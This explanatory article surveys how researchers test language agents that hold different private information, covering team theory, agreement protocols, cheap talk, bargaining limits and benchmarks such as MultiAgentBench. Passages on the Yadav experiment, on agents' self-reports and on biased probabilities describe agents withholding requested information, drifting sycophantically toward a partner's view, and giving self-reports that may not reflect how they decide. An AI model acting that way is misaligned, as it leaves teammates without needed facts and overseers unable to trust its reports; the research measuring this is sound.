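# Measuring coordination, negotiation and information sharing among language agents that know different things

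## What is measured when agents know different things

Developers increasingly build AI systems as teams of programs, in which one plans, another carries out the work and a third checks it. These programs often start with different information. One may have the customer's order and another the warehouse records. In a sale, the buyer's program is given the buyer's budget, and the seller's program is given the lowest price the seller will take. Researchers now test whether such programs share important information, coordinate their actions, and reach good bargains when their interests differ.

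Economists use the term asymmetric information when parties hold different facts relevant to the same decision or bargain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the standard example of a used car, which comes from the economist George Akerlof. The seller knows the car's condition, but the buyer does not and has no good reason to trust the seller, so a good car can go unsold even though both would have gained from the sale. Even agents with identical interests can fail because a message has to be short or a decision quick. Facts that one agent holds at the start are private information, and facts that all of them hold are shared information. Pooled information is everything the agents know between them, as if one agent held it.

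Much of this work belongs to, or borrows from, the field of cooperative AI. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) define the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They take each party's preferences as given and treat making a machine want what its owner wants as a separate, "vertical" problem. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, which arise between parties whose preferences all count. They name four capabilities that cooperation draws on: understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and laws. They also warn that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude or coerce outsiders.

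### Language agents and their messages

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own it keeps no record between calls and cannot act on anything. A language agent is a model running in a loop, where it reads observations and messages and then sends messages or takes actions. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which software turns events into text, the model chooses an action, and the software describes the resulting change in the next round of text. Most agents also have a memory. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) formally describes an agent that stores each observation, action and tool result, and retrieves what is relevant before it chooses again.

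An agent can send a message as one of its actions, and delivering it usually means adding its words to the text that the other agent reads on its next turn. Two copies of one model have the same training, but if only one has read the warehouse records, the other doesn't have that information until it gets it from a message or a shared file. In *CollabSim*, a framework for experiments with such agents by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), a controller program runs the exchange. On each turn, it combines public news and private facts into the text one agent will read, prompts that agent for an action, checks the action against the rules, and updates the situation before the next turn.

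### The four parts of a test

Chen and colleagues write an experiment down as a tuple, (*A*, *S*, {*X*ᵢ}, {*O*ᵢ}, *T*): a set of agents, the possible states of the task, the actions open to each agent, the observations each can receive, and a condition for stopping. That is enough to run the task. To compare one experiment with another, a reader needs less notation and slightly different information:

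1. who receives which facts;
2. which messages can pass;
3. who gains from which outcome;
4. what the experimenters score.

How a task distributes facts among agents affects what it measures. In a hidden profile, a design from the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, a group chooses among candidates. The shared facts favour a wrong candidate, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling its members' private facts. In a map task, a guide sees landmarks and a route, while a follower sees only the landmarks and has to draw the route from the guide's description. The two designs test different habits because the follower knows from the start that the guide has the missing information, while members of a hidden-profile group may not know that anything is missing.

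Experimenters can limit the length of messages, their number or who may receive them. *MT-PingEval* (2026) keeps the total amount of text constant in its private-information games and varies the number of turns, which separates the value of going back and forth from the value of saying more. Agents can also share information without words. In some runs, Chen and colleagues let the guide watch the follower's drawing as it grows, so the guide can see a wrong turn without being told about it.

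Changing the rewards can change what a test measures, even when the facts and messages stay the same. In DayTrader, also part of *CollabSim*, each agent divides money every round between a private investment, which pays only that agent, and a group investment, which yields more in total but pays everyone equally. Telling each agent to care only about the group's total removes the conflict between its own gain and the group's.

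### One map in two halves

What to score depends on what can go wrong, and a small example helps distinguish the possible failures. It is similar to, but simpler than, the split-maze benchmark that Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) built for *The Collaboration Gap*.

Three roads lead from a station to a hospital. Agent A sees the western half of the map, where the north and south roads are open and the middle road is blocked. Agent B sees the eastern half, where the middle and south roads are open and the north road is blocked. They exchange messages, and then each names a road. They succeed if both name the same road and it is open from end to end. Only the south road qualifies, and neither agent can tell this from its own half.

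Suppose A proposes the north road and B agrees without mentioning the blockage. Their actions fit together, but they fail at information sharing because B did not share the fact A needed. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) divides such failures into sufficiency, selection and utilization. If the rules allow B to report only how many roads are open on its side, B can accurately answer "two", but the format cannot convey what A needs to know (sufficiency). If B may write freely but describes the scenery, it has sent the wrong facts (selection). If B reports the blockage and A still names the north road, A has not used the fact (utilization). All three failures produce the same wrong answer, so counting wrong answers does not distinguish them.

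Now suppose the middle road is open along its whole length and the agents share every fact. Both know that the middle and south roads work, but A names south, B names middle, and they fail again. They have all the facts about the map but no common plan, so this is a failure of coordination. When agents have identical aims, such a failure can be easy to fix. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that one agent can announce its choice and the rest can follow, because nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. Both sides must understand the announcement in the same way, which is part of what Dafoe and colleagues call common ground. If A numbers the roads from the top of the map and B from the bottom, "take road one" sends them to different places.

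Agents have to negotiate when they want different outcomes. Suppose agents A and B represent two delivery firms whose vans must travel together. The south road earns A's firm a profit of 8 and B's firm 4, while the middle road earns them 5 and 9. If the agents cannot agree, neither firm delivers or earns anything. The surplus, which is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, is 12 on the south road and 14 on the middle road. If the agents settle on the south road, they reach a deal but miss 2 units of possible gain, and A's firm gets two thirds of the surplus. A study that reports only how often agents reach agreement omits how much possible gain they missed and how they divided the surplus.

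If each agent knows only its own firm's figures, A has a reason to pretend that the middle road is worth almost nothing to it, and B has to guess whether that is true. A larger demand gains more if accepted but is more likely to be refused. Some pairs will therefore make incompatible demands and get nothing, even though either road would have left both better off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* attributes such breakdowns to incentives rather than a lack of skill, and concludes that more capable agents may not avoid them.

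Tests often combine information sharing, coordination and negotiation. The game in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) gives agents private project assignments, with some goals that are compatible and some that conflict. Agents could do poorly because one didn't share a fact, because they planned badly together, or because one drove a hard bargain, and finding out which requires reading the transcript.

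### Common interest and mixed motives

The first two versions of the map problem are common-interest tasks, in which all agents have the same preferences over outcomes, as when a team wins or loses together. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win are rivals, even though their aims are symmetric, because each prefers a different winner. The version with the two firms is a mixed-motive task, in which the firms' interests partly conflict. In pure conflict, one side's gain is always the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare. They consider the 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two options and rank the results, and the great majority contain some common interest.

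How to read a transcript depends on whether the agents share a goal. Keeping quiet about a blocked road is a mistake in a common-interest task, but an agent that keeps quiet about its profit figures while bargaining may be playing well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines miscoordination as falling short of the best result when everyone has the same goal, and conflict as any mixed-motive outcome in which someone could have done better without anyone doing worse. By that definition, the two firms are in conflict only if their talks collapse. Settling on the south road wastes some surplus, but neither firm could improve on it except at the other's expense.

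### Ability and willingness

An agent that sends nothing may not have realized that its information mattered, or it may have realized this and still not sent it. Better instructions might fix the first problem but do little for the second. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish the two.

Ten agents play for twenty rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, and a public directory shows who holds what. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. Agents can request and send information for free, and the sender keeps its own copy. All agents are instructed to maximise the group's revenue *W*, which is the sum of every agent's own revenue *R*ᵢ. An agent's *R*ᵢ depends only on the tasks it submits, so answering a request can raise *W* without changing the sender's *R*ᵢ, and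 the sender has no selfish reason to refuse. Because requests made in one round lead to finished tasks in the next, perfect play completes about 10 × 2 tasks every two rounds, or roughly 200 in all, which gives the experimenters an upper limit to compare results against.

They then automate one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software issues all the requests and the agents decide only whether to answer, so a shortfall suggests that the agents are withholding or delaying information. In the other, software truthfully answers every request and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit, so a shortfall suggests that they lack competence.

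This is a neat design, but "willingness" can only be a label for behaviour, because a model that loses track of a request in a long prompt behaves much like one that declines it. Yadav and colleagues also read the private reasoning that the agents wrote before acting, though they grant that such text may rationalise a choice rather than determine it.

### Outcome scores, process scores and judges

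An outcome score measures what the team achieved, such as whether it chose the right road, how many tasks it finished, or how large the surplus was. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of larger groups, measures the share of agents that submit the correct answer and counts a run as successful only if all of them do. If A names the south road and B the north, the share is one half and the run fails.

Process scores measure what agents do before they reach the final outcome. Yadav and colleagues compute a response rate, the percentage of requests that receive a truthful reply, and a pipeline efficiency, the fraction of tasks an agent submits out of those for which it already holds every piece. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) measures in more detail how information becomes shared and whether it is later retained or lost. In the map example, that would mean tracking the sentence "the north road is blocked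 in the east" from B's first message to A's final choice.

The case for process scores is that a good outcome is weak evidence of teamwork. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) argues that any system with enough computing power can raise its task success, whether or not its agents coordinate. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) notes that evaluations look almost exclusively at outputs, although software can log the exact time of every message and every file read or write. But process scores are easy to misread. Few messages per task can mean that agents are working efficiently or that they are not telling each other enough. Chen and colleagues also question each agent after every action about the state of the task, its partners' intentions and its own reasoning, but they caution that these self-reports can differ from how the agent actually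 decides.

Counts cannot show whether a message was clear or a plan sensible, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that scores or classifies other agents' transcripts. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses one to rate communication on a five-point scale. A judge is less risky when it only extracts a fact, such as which road the agents chose, because anyone can check the answer against the transcript. Ratings of communication cannot be checked this way, so they need to be compared with human ratings before they can be given much weight.

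### Baselines and partners

Some teams fail because the problem is too hard for the model, even when one agent has all the information. To check for this, experimenters give a single agent the pooled information, here both halves of the map, and score it on the same problem. This score is the solo baseline, and the collaboration gap is the solo baseline minus the team's score. If a single agent found the open road on 90 maps out of 100 and a pair found it on 60, the gap would be 30 points. The ten maps on which the single agent failed would provide little evidence about teamwork.

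The subtraction is meaningful only if both sides have the same information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relies on a theorem by Ao and colleagues for this point. When two set-ups also differ in their tools, retrieved text or transcript length, nobody can tell whether a difference in performance comes from coordination or from information. Even a careful solo baseline doesn't fully remove this problem, because a team has to read a conversation that the single agent never sees.

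Scores also depend on the partner. A team consists of copies of one model in self-play and of different models in cross-play. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), for example, mixes models at the cooperative card game Hanabi. The terms come from older work on agents that learn by trial and error. Partners that train together can settle on private conventions that no outsider understands, and self-play scores don't reflect this, so *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) also paired agents from separate training runs. The analogy with language agents is loose, because two copies of a model have not practised together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) still uses the word self-play for them, partly because developers may tune a model to work well with copies of itself. Two copies may also share unstated habits, such as numbering the roads from the top. Cross-play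 is therefore the closer guide to how agents from different companies will work together.

### The kinds of evidence

Most studies of these questions fall into one of the groups below. Theoretical studies control the facts and rewards most tightly, and those in the last row control them least.

| Kind of evidence | What it holds fixed | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Facts, rewards and idealised agents | The best possible prediction, joint action or bargain |
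| Broad task suites | Scenario, roles and permitted message routes | Task success, milestones, judged communication |
| Hidden profiles and similar splits | Each agent's private and shared facts | Whether private facts surface; whether the group chooses correctly |
| Larger groups with scattered data | Each agent's share of the data; the correct answer | Share of agents with the right answer; message and computing costs |
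| Cooperative puzzles | Who sees the problem and who holds the instructions | Solutions, misunderstandings and repairs |
| Negotiation with private values | Each side's values and the result of no deal | Agreement, surplus and its division |
| Privacy tests | Which facts the task needs and which should stay private | Task success and leaks |
| Unfamiliar partners, markets, working systems | Sometimes only the rules of interaction | Cross-play scores, market results, recorded failures |

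## What ideal communicators and bargainers could achieve

A team that solves 60 problems out of 100 may have communicated badly, or it may have done as well as anyone could with the messages the rules allowed. A reader can tell which only by knowing what perfect reasoners would achieve with the same facts, messages and incentives. Economists and computer scientists have worked out such limits for some idealised teams and bargainers.

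### The best rules for a team

The economist Jacob Marschak introduced the theory of teams in 1955 and later developed it with Roy Radner. In this theory, a team has a single payoff that every member wants to maximise, but its members observe different things. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, sets out the general problem. The team does not know the relevant facts, θ, but it does know how probable each possibility is. Member *i* observes *x*ᵢ, which is a part of those facts or a clue to them. The team chooses a policy *d*ᵢ for each member in advance, which fixes a decision for every possible observation. It chooses all the policies together to maximise

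E[*u*(θ, *d*₁(*x*₁), …, *d*ₙ(*x*ₙ))],

where *u* is the common payoff and E is the average over the possible facts.

In Arrow's example, several managers each control one resource and know only how much of that resource there is. Each unit of a joint product needs one unit of every resource, so anything a manager contributes beyond the smallest contribution is wasted. Each manager can also put the resource to a separate, less valuable use. Arrow proves that under the best policies, every manager contributes everything up to a common cap and puts the rest to separate use.

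Suppose two managers have independent stocks, each equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. A unit of the joint product is worth 1, and a unit of either resource in separate use is worth 1/4. Arrow's formula then caps each manager's contribution at 1/2. Compared with making no joint product, the capped policies gain about 0.104 on average. If both managers knew both stocks, each would contribute an amount equal to the smaller stock, and the average gain would be about 0.167. Without messages, even the most skilful managers can therefore achieve only five eighths of the gain that pooled information would allow.

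This means part of the collaboration gap may be due to the channel, because the solo baseline uses pooled information even when the team has only a narrow channel. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, apply team theory to language agents with a wider channel. They build decision problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents, and identify a minimal set of facts that settles each one. Across eight models and twelve collections of documents, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when a team held these facts separately than when one model held them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when team members had to find their facts in longer source material. The agents could pass the facts on in ordinary sentences, so most of the 22.9 points probably reflects how they communicated, although limits on message length may account for some of it.

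Arrow's managers decide once, but when a team acts over many steps, each member's policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations that member might have made. The number of possible policies therefore grows very quickly with the number of steps. With two possible observations, two actions and five steps, one agent has 31 possible histories and 2³¹, or about two billion, policies. Two agents have about 4.6 quintillion pairs of policies.

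Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that even for two agents, deciding whether some pair of policies reaches a given score is as hard as any problem in the class NEXP. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) The result holds even when the two agents' observations together determine the state of the world. A single agent with both observations would face an ordinary Markov decision process, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

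Communication can remove much of this difficulty. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) adds messages to the model and assumes they arrive instantly and without error. If sending messages also doesn't reduce the team's reward, the problem drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as planning for one agent with incomplete observations.

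These results are about the worst case. Arrow's problem is easy to solve, and experimenters can choose puzzles small enough to solve exactly. But for a long and realistic task, the best possible team score may be impractical to compute, so experimenters have to use the solo baseline instead.

### Agreement without pooled information

A theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 suggests that two agents could reach agreement by repeatedly exchanging only their current estimates. It concerns Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities correctly as they learn, and who have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities given the same information. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, says that such agents can never "agree to disagree". If their opinions are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so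 on, then the opinions must be equal.

An honest estimate is evidence, so if Alice thinks an event has a 70 percent chance and Bob thinks 40 percent, each should ask what the other must have seen to arrive at that number. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that when the number of possible states is finite, agents who keep announcing their revised estimates agree after a finite number of rounds. Aaronson shows that two agents can agree within ε with high probability by exchanging only on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows.

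But the estimate they agree on can be useless. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a minimal example. Alice and Bob each see the result of their own private fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. They have to predict the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Whatever Alice's bit is, Bob's is equally likely to match it or differ from it, so she puts the probability that the XOR is 1 at 1/2. Bob does the same. They agree from the start, and exchanging estimates tells neither of them anything about the other's bit, even though the two bits together determine the answer. If Alice sent her bit instead of her estimate, Bob could work out the XOR.

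Frongillo and colleagues also identify a condition under which agreement does imply accuracy, which is that the two agents' signals are substitutes. Signals are substitutes if learning one is worth less to somebody who already knows the other, as with two thermometers in the same room. Formally, Alice's signal must reduce the expected squared error of a prediction by no more for somebody who knows Bob's signal than for somebody who does not, whatever the two agents have already revealed in conversation. In the XOR example, Alice's bit reduces the error by 1/4 for somebody who knows Bob's bit and by nothing for somebody who does not, so the condition fails. When the condition holds, agents who nearly agree are also near the estimate they would reach by pooling their information.

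Tests of information sharing tend to divide facts so that each part means little without the others, which is the opposite of the thermometer case. In these tests, quick agreement is poor evidence that the agents have pooled what they know.

### Exchanging probabilities or choices

Language agents are not perfect Bayesians, so theorists have looked for weaker assumptions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption of perfect reasoning with calibration conditions. An agent is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the events occur. For example, when it gives actions a 70 percent chance of being right, about 70 percent of them are right.

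Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, use this idea to study what agents should send when they cannot send everything. They compare agents that exchange proposed actions with agents that exchange probabilities. Their theoretical example, chained parities, shows how large the difference can be.

In the three-bit version, Alice sees *b*₁ and *b*₃, and Bob sees *b*₂. Each bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agents must choose action 0 or action 1, and the probability that action 1 is correct is

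*p*\* = 1/2 + 0.20 *b*₁ + 0.15 *b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10 *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃.

Both agents know the formula, in which each term multiplies the previous product by one more bit. Alice can't use *b*₃ until she knows *b*₂, and Bob can't use *b*₂ until he knows *b*₁.

Let the bits be +1, −1 and +1. If the agents exchange probabilities, the conversation goes as follows:

1. Alice knows *b*₁. The other two terms contain Bob's bit and average to zero for her, so she reports 0.70.
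2. Bob knows that Alice's first report could only have been 0.70 or 0.30, so 0.70 reveals that *b*₁ is +1. He adds his own term, −0.15, and reports 0.55.
3. Alice knows that Bob would have reported 0.85 if *b*₂ had been +1, so she learns that it is −1. She adds the last term, −0.10, and reaches 0.45.

The best choice is therefore action 0, which the agents have found. Each report encodes the whole history of the conversation in one number, and each round adds one fact. The same argument works for any number of bits, as long as different histories always lead to different numbers. The expected squared error above the unavoidable minimum falls from 0.0325 after the first report to 0.01 after the second and zero after the third.

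Now suppose that the agents can tell each other only which action they prefer. Alice names action 1, since her probability of 0.70 is above 1/2, and Bob infers that *b*₁ is +1. His probability is now 0.85 or 0.55, depending on his own bit, but both are above 1/2, so he names action 1 either way. Alice therefore learns nothing about Bob's bit, and further rounds would only repeat the same answers. Bob's bit can never reverse the choice by itself, because it shifts the probability by 0.15 and Alice's shifts it by 0.20.

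The cases with *b*₁ = +1 are enough to calculate how often the agents choose wrongly, because those with *b*₁ = −1 are mirror images.

| *b*₂ | *b*₃ | Pooled probability that action 1 is correct | Best action | Action both agents name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |

The four rows are equally likely, so agents that exchange actions miss the best action in a quarter of cases. They are right 70 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 72.5 percent achieved by the best use of the pooled information, because the missed cases are nearly coin tosses anyway. If Bob told Alice his bit, she would know everything after one message, so the example does not show that probabilities are the best possible message. The comparison is useful when a full account of the evidence would be too long to send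 or too hard for the other agent to use.

### What happens when the probabilities are biased

The argument depends on Alice being able to work backwards from Bob's number. Shi and colleagues examine two common biases in language models. One is stating probabilities that are too extreme or too mild. The other is sycophancy, which here means drifting towards whatever the previous speaker reported. They write the biased report in round *k* as

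1/2 + *c*(*p*ₖ − 1/2) + λ(*p*ₖ₋₁ − 1/2),

where *p*ₖ is the correct probability, *c* is the scale of the agent's confidence and λ is the pull of the previous report. An unbiased agent has *c* = 1 and λ = 0.

In the example above, Bob should report 0.55, but if λ is 0.8, he reports 0.71. Alice expects either 0.55 or 0.85, so she reads 0.71 as 0.85, which is closer, and gets his bit wrong. If she knew his habits, she could correct for them, because a report of 0.71 after a report of 0.70 always means that he should have reported 0.55. Shi and colleagues prove that such a correction can recover the right probability in their model. A program can learn the correction from past conversations with known answers, as long as it sees both the current report and the one before.

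They tested the theory on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. For each round of conversation they trained a small new network from scratch, so any improvement had to come through the messages. On chained parities with 30 bits, the networks that exchanged probabilities followed the theoretical curve over five rounds, while those that exchanged actions stalled as predicted.

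The next experiment used mazes adapted from Davidson and colleagues' work on the collaboration gap. Each maze had 36 cells and one correct path, and each agent saw a random half of the cells. The agents conferred for four rounds before every move. Trained networks that exchanged probabilities solved more mazes with each round, while those that exchanged actions did not. At one junction, the first network gave 49 percent to moving right and 39 percent to moving down, the correct move. Its partner raised "down" to 89 percent, and two more rounds raised it to 99 percent. When the experimenters added both biases to the reports, performance collapsed and got worse over the rounds. A correction based on the current and previous reports restored nearly all of the lost performance.

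Four pretrained models from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4) did much worse. Shi and colleagues ran each of them ten times on 30 mazes, and a single wrong move ended an attempt. Asking the models to write down probabilities worked slightly better than exchanging actions for GPT-4.1-mini, and about as well or worse for the other three. This is probably because the stated probabilities did not match how often the models were right, so a partner could not rely on them. Correcting the probabilities with a small network trained on 100 other mazes reduced the calibration error of all four models and at least doubled their average success after four rounds.

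Some of this improvement came from learning the maze layout rather than from better use of a partner's evidence. The path ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any report favouring "up" or "left" with equal chances of "down" and "right" worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction was slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which is modest evidence that it learned more than the layout. Even the corrected models performed far worse than the small networks trained on mazes. A correction can't supply facts missing from a report, and the receiving model still has to reason well about the numbers.

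Estimating a model's probability by asking it the same question ten times and counting its answers helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the correction did, but it did not help GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers were overconfident. Longer messages are not always better either, since success was close to zero when GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 percent of the mazes when it saw the whole map. But the prompts told the models that their moves were timed and that they should hurry, so this result is weak evidence about what free conversation could achieve under better conditions.

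### Messages between parties with different interests

In the cases discussed so far, everyone has had a reason to be honest. Most messages between bargaining agents are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed how much such messages can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

Suppose a branch office knows how much money it needs, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. Head office does not know this amount but wants to give the branch exactly that much, while the branch wants 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount given and the amount it wants. If head office believed every exact claim, a branch that needed 0.4 would claim 0.5. Head office would expect this and discount the claim, so exact claims can't remain credible.

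A vague message can still be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the branch reveals only whether its need is below or above 0.3, and head office sends 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoint of each range. A branch that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two amounts, so it is indifferent between them. Branches with lower needs prefer the smaller amount and those with higher needs prefer the larger one, so no branch gains by lying. If the branch's bias were smaller, it could credibly use finer categories. If the bias were 0.25 or more, no message could convey anything.

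An agent that gives vague answers in a mixed-motive task may therefore be communicating as well as its incentives allow. The theory doesn't guarantee even that much communication, because even when both sides want the same thing, there is always another equilibrium in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them.

### Why perfect negotiators sometimes fail

A buyer and a seller both have a reason to misstate what an object is worth to them. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) ask whether any procedure could still guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

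They assume that each side knows its own value and knows only the probabilities of the other's. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap. They show that no procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then;
- neither side can expect to gain by misstating its value;
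- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody outside the deal subsidises it.

The result covers every possible form of bargaining, including any conversation beforehand. The proof uses the revelation principle. Any bargaining game can be replaced by an imaginary broker who asks both sides for their true values and then plays the strategies that rational players would have used. Lying to the broker could help a player only if the player's original strategy had not been the best one. Studying procedures in which both sides report honestly is therefore enough to find the limits of all bargaining games.

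A simple scheme shows why rewarding honesty can require outside money. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When they trade, the buyer pays the seller's stated value and the seller receives the buyer's stated value. Neither side can improve its own price by lying, and they trade whenever the buyer's value is higher. But if the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.6. Each side gains 0.2, but the trade creates only 0.2 in total, so somebody else has to provide the other 0.2. The shortfall averages 1/6 over all pairs of values, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no scheme that always trades when it should can work with a smaller subsidy.

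Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this case the best feasible procedure trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Bargaining can achieve this if both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the average whenever the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's demand. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had found an equilibrium of this game in which a seller with value *s* asks for (2/3)*s* + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers (2/3)*b* + 1/12. With values of 0.4 and 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though both have bargained as well as possible.

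The share of the possible surplus that survives follows from a short calculation. If trade always took place when the buyer's value was higher, the average gain would be 1/6. Let *g* be the difference between the buyer's value and the seller's. Its density is 1 − *g* for positive values, so trading only when *g* is at least 1/4 gives an average gain of

∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g*, from 1/4 to 1, which equals 9/64.

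Even perfect bargaining achieves only 27/32 of the available surplus (9/64 divided by 1/6), or about 84 percent. The share of worthwhile deals that fail is larger than the share of surplus lost, because the failed deals are those with the least to gain. Trade would benefit both sides in half of all pairs but takes place in only 9/32 of all pairs, so about 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail.

An experimenter who drew values in this way and counted deals could mistake ideal bargaining for incompetence. A score above 27/32 could also be misread, since it would suggest that the agents were honest or trusting rather than unusually good at bargaining for their owners. Two agents that told each other their true values and split the difference would capture all of the surplus, but either would lose out to a partner that exaggerated.

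These numbers apply only to this set-up. If every possible buyer values the object more than every possible seller, a fixed price between the two ranges produces a deal every time, so rational bargainers should never fail to agree. Full efficiency is also possible in some cases where values are not continuous. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, where a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of results in which trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that getting both sides to take part can cost less when one of them owns several different assets that can partly replace one another.

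## MultiAgentBench and other broad suites scored by milestones and model judges

Theorists can calculate the best team decision or bargain only when every party's facts and payoffs are specified. Designers of broad task suites give up that precision to test agents on more varied work, such as writing software or diagnosing a slow database. Few of these tasks have a known best result, so the designers score them with rules, checklists and model judges. *BattleAgentBench* (2024), an early suite, has seven stages at three levels of difficulty, ranging from one agent navigating alone to several agents cooperating and competing. *MultiAgentBench*, which Zhu and colleagues released in March 2025, has six scenarios, and several groups have since rerun parts of it with newer models.

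### How a run works

The suite runs on a program called MARBLE. A configuration file lists the agents, their profiles and the relationships between them, such as "collaborates", "supervises" or "negotiates". MARBLE lets two agents exchange messages only if a relationship connects them. In each round, the agents read the task, their memories and any new messages, then act by calling functions that place a block, query a database or make an offer. MARBLE records the results in each agent's own memory and in a shared memory, so some information can reach the whole team without any agent sending it.

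Experimenters can arrange the agents in four ways:

- **Star:** one planner gives tasks to all the other agents and collects their results.
- **Tree:** a top planner delegates to lower planners, who direct the workers.
- **Chain:** each agent passes its decision to the next.
- **Graph:** the agents talk to each other directly and plan for themselves.

At the end of a run, the team receives a task score for its result and a coordination score for its teamwork. The coordination score is the average of two ratings by a model judge, one for communication and one for planning, each on a five-point scale. Communication scores zero if the agents exchange no messages. Zhu and colleagues multiply five-point ratings by 20 to get scores out of 100. Since the lowest rating on the research task is 1, a team that produces no coherent research idea still scores 20.

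### What the agents know in each scenario

| Scenario | Task | Private information | Basis of the task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Propose a new idea after reading a paper's introduction | Little; each agent has the profile of one of the paper's authors | Judged innovation, safety and feasibility |
| Minecraft | Build a structure from a full description | Almost none | Share of blocks with the right type, place and direction |
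| Database | Find which of five faults is slowing a database | Whatever each agent has looked up so far | Whether either of two guesses is right |
| Coding | Write a program | Little; agents have different skills | Whether the program follows instructions, runs and is well written |
| Bargaining | Two buyers and two sellers negotiate over a product | Each agent's budget or sales aims, priorities and strategy | Judged strategy, progress and interaction |
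| Werewolf | Villagers try to find the werewolves among them | Hidden roles and discoveries made at night | Daily goals completed and games won |

In the first four scenarios, the agents share a goal and can find most of the same facts. For example, the five database agents each investigate a different fault, but all can query the whole database. If one doesn't report what it found, another can look it up. So these scenarios provide little evidence about whether agents share information that no other agent can get.

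The database scores are also no clear improvement on guessing. A team that picked two of the five faults at random would be right 40 percent of the time on average, and with only 50 test cases, it would usually score between 26 and 54 percent. The five models tested scored between 28.5 and 53 percent. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that some faults occur together. For instance, fetching a large amount of data requires inserting it first, so an answer marked wrong may describe a real problem.

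Agents have more to hide in the bargaining task. The products come from a list of 100 Amazon items, and each agent has a personality, a negotiating style and a strategy written by a model. In one example, the listed price is $14.99 and the buyer starts with a budget of $12. But MARBLE's communication module keeps profiles of the other agents, so the budget may be less private than it looks. The judge rates how well the agents argue and whether they make progress. Unlike later negotiation experiments, the benchmark doesn't calculate how much either side gained. In the sample summary of a negotiation, an agent labelled "Buyer" offers a discount and proposes bundles, as a seller would. Either the agent played the wrong role or the model that wrote the summary mixed up the roles.

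### Secrets in Werewolf

Werewolf has the clearest information asymmetry. The werewolves know each other and kill a player each night. The villagers do not know who the werewolves are, but some have special powers. Each night the seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, the guard protects a player, and the witch may use an antidote or a poison, each only once per game. During the day the surviving players talk and vote to remove a suspect. All messages pass through the game software, which controls what each player sees.

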